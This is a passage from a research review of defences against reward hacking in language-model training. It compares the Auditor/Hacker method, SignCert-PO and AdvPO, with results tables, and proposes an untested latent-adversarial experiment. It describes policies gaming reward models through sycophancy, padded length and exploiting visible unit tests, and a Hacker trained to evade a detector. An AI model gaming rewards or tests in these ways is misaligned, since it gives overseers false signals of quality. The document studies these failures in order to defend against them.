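In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average A of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, responses with those averages would keep 79% and about 4% of their reward, respectively. The formula assumes positive scores, because scaling a negative score towards zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, length bias and code gaming. In code gaming, the policy exploits visible unit tests instead of solving the problem. They compared the method with their own runs of Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

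| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Response length (tokens) | Similarity to reference summary | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary policy training | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
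| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three exploits more than Adv-RM did and preserved more of the gains from policy training. Retraining on the Hacker's responses ranked between the two in reducing exploits but below both on helpfulness, summary similarity and coding problems solved. The Auditor therefore seems to reduce exploits more than Adv-RM partly because of better examples and partly because it uses a detector. GPT-4o preferred the Auditor's policies to the starting model 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 59% to 66% for Adv-RM's policies.

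The most interesting finding for LAT concerns where the information that separates good responses from exploits lies. The reward model gave high scores to all 500 good responses and 500 exploits in the test, with nearly equal averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor separated the two groups well, averaging 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, using the text alone, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

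So the reward model's last vector contained information that could identify exploits, even though its score used little of it. A last-layer adversary only pushes along the reward head's weights, so it would not direct training towards this information. An adversary at an earlier layer could produce more varied changes, but nobody has tested whether these would include the changes that the Auditor detects.

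### Transfer between kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues also trained an Auditor on one kind of exploit and tested it on another. This is closer to a test on undiscovered exploits than the experiments on Adv-RM are.

An Auditor trained only on sycophancy or only on length bias reduced the other almost as much as one trained on all three kinds. Training on length bias alone cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, compared with 39.2% after training on all three. Training on sycophancy alone cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, compared with 165 after training on all three. This transfer was much stronger than in *HARVE*, where an edit aimed at some reward-hacking patterns gave little benefit on others.

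By contrast, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training on all three kinds reduced it to 21.4%. Even the smaller reduction may have had little to do with detection, since the Auditor's area under the ROC curve was only 0.55 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance) when the training and test kinds differed and one of them was code gaming.

In the main experiments on Llama-2-7B, an ordinary KL penalty reduced code gaming from 60.8% to 47.9%, about as much as the sycophancy-trained Auditor did. The Auditor might have helped partly by shrinking rewards in general, which gives the KL penalty more influence. A control that scales rewards randomly would help settle this.

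Exploitation also transferred between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. A single undiscovered weakness in a judge could therefore cause problems in the policy on other tasks too.

The Auditor stays fixed while the final policy trains against it. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is safe because the Auditor has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it. In their tests, it still misclassified about 4% to 9% of responses of each kind, and policy training favours the exploits it misses. The rate of code gaming was still 18.4% after policy training, compared with 3.8% for the starting model, which suggests that the Auditor misses some of them.

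### Perturbing the reward head

Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), from Ono and colleagues, changes only how much the policy learns from each response. It doesn't use examples of exploits or train the reward model further.

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average. Policy training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward head would have to change to flip the sign.

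Let h be the response's last-layer activations and h̄ the group's average activations. The advantage is w·(h − h̄), where w is the reward head. If w changes by δ, the advantage changes by δ·(h − h̄). The most damaging change of a given length points directly along or against h − h̄, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

A small radius Δ means that a slightly different reward head would have given the opposite verdict. The radius is small when the advantage is small or when the response's activations are unusual for its group.

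SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the response's radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but one is 1 away from the group average and the other is 8 away. Their radii are 2 and 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the first response gets a weight of 0.75, so training still makes it more likely. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

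The head radius depends on more than the size of the advantage, unlike the radius for perturbed activations, |A|/‖w‖, so perturbing the head adds information that last-layer LAT can't provide. The head radius also predicted how often the sign stayed the same under random noise, with a rank correlation of 0.72 when the noise affected the whole reward model and 0.67 when it affected the input embeddings.

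The method could still miss an exploit once it becomes common. If every response in a group contains the same padding, h̄ reflects the padding too, so the padding doesn't make any response stand out.

Ono and colleagues tested the method with gold reward models, as Gao and colleagues had done. They used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response at the end of training. The first four result columns cover summaries of Reddit posts, and the last two cover general instructions from AlpacaFarm.

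| Training | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary policy training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Three reward models combined | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
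| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did slightly worse than ordinary training and much worse than BSPO, which keeps the policy's responses close to those its starting model would produce.

The 39-point gain for Pythia 1B mostly reflects how far the results of ordinary training had fallen by the end. At its best point, ordinary training reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Stopping there would have recovered most of the difference, but a developer without a gold model might not know when to stop.

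The researchers also used the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have in practice, to choose each method's settings, including the proportion of responses whose weights turn negative. The ranking of methods still held when Gemma-3-27B, a language model from a different family, judged the Pythia 1B policies. SignCert-PO scored 43.7%, AdvPO 25.1% and ordinary training 13.3%.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With the KL coefficient β as low as 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The method helped most when the reward model was trained on little preference data, which fits the idea that it compensates for an unreliable reward model. It added almost no time to each training step.

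### Using the training data to estimate uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed AdvPO, which estimates a reward model's uncertainty from its last-layer activations. As Ono and colleagues describe it, AdvPO uses the preference data the reward model was trained on to work out which reward functions are plausible, then trains the policy against a pessimistic one. It needs no examples of exploits, but developers often lack the original preference data for reward models they download.

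Ono and colleagues derive a related Bayesian calculation that shows why the preference data are useful. For each training pair, take the difference u between the two responses' activations. The matrix H adds up u·uᵀ over all pairs, giving more weight to close comparisons, and then adds a constant to its diagonal. The uncertainty in a response's advantage is

‖H^(−1/2)(h − h̄)‖.

Suppose the training pairs varied a lot along one activation and little along another, so that H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response that differs from its group by 1 along the first activation has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a difference of 1 along the second gives an uncertainty of 1. SignCert-PO would treat the two differences equally because it has no information about which differences the training data covered.

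This kind of uncertainty should help against exploits in directions that the preference data cover poorly. It would help less against length bias if the data contain many long and short responses, because the reward model could then be wrong about length and still have low uncertainty.

AdvPO trailed SignCert-PO in all six settings above, but Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own version, so their results may understate how well it can do. Beigi's comparison may likewise understate Adv-RM, since in both cases the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method.

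### The untested combination

LAT on a reward model would have to compete with these alternatives. The table shows how the evidence for each was gathered.

| Method | Examples of exploits needed | Exploits withheld from training | Judge of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbations alone | None | All four attacks | No policy training |
| Tamber's combined model | Automatic edits and inserted sentences | Word swaps | Gemini 3 Flash |
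| Adv-RM | About 1,000, found by a policy | None | Reward models and language models |
| Auditor | Hacker responses | Whole kinds of exploit, in the transfer tests | GPT-4o, GPT-4, reference summaries and unit tests |
| SignCert-PO | None | No specific kind | Gold models and Gemma 3 |
| AdvPO, in Ono's version | None | No specific kind | Gold models and Gemma 3 |

People judged Adv-RM's attacks, but none of these studies had people judge the trained policies. Only the held-out unit tests in the table measure policy quality without relying on a learned judge or a comparison with reference text. None of the studies tested a value judge, because they all used ordinary preference data or gold models.

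A limited, preliminary literature search found no study that trained a reward model or value judge under hidden-layer perturbations and then optimised a policy against it. Relevant work may exist under another name. Tamber and colleagues came closest, but they perturbed only the embeddings and combined those perturbations with altered text before training a policy.

Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical reward models with no perturbation, random perturbations, embedding attacks and hidden-layer attacks. They would then train a policy against each reward model and compare the policies' true quality at the same KL divergence. Comparing the attacks with random perturbations would show whether the adversary's search matters, and comparing the two kinds of attack would show whether it helps to attack hidden layers rather than embeddings. Researchers would have to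 choose the layer and ε before seeing which exploits the policies found.
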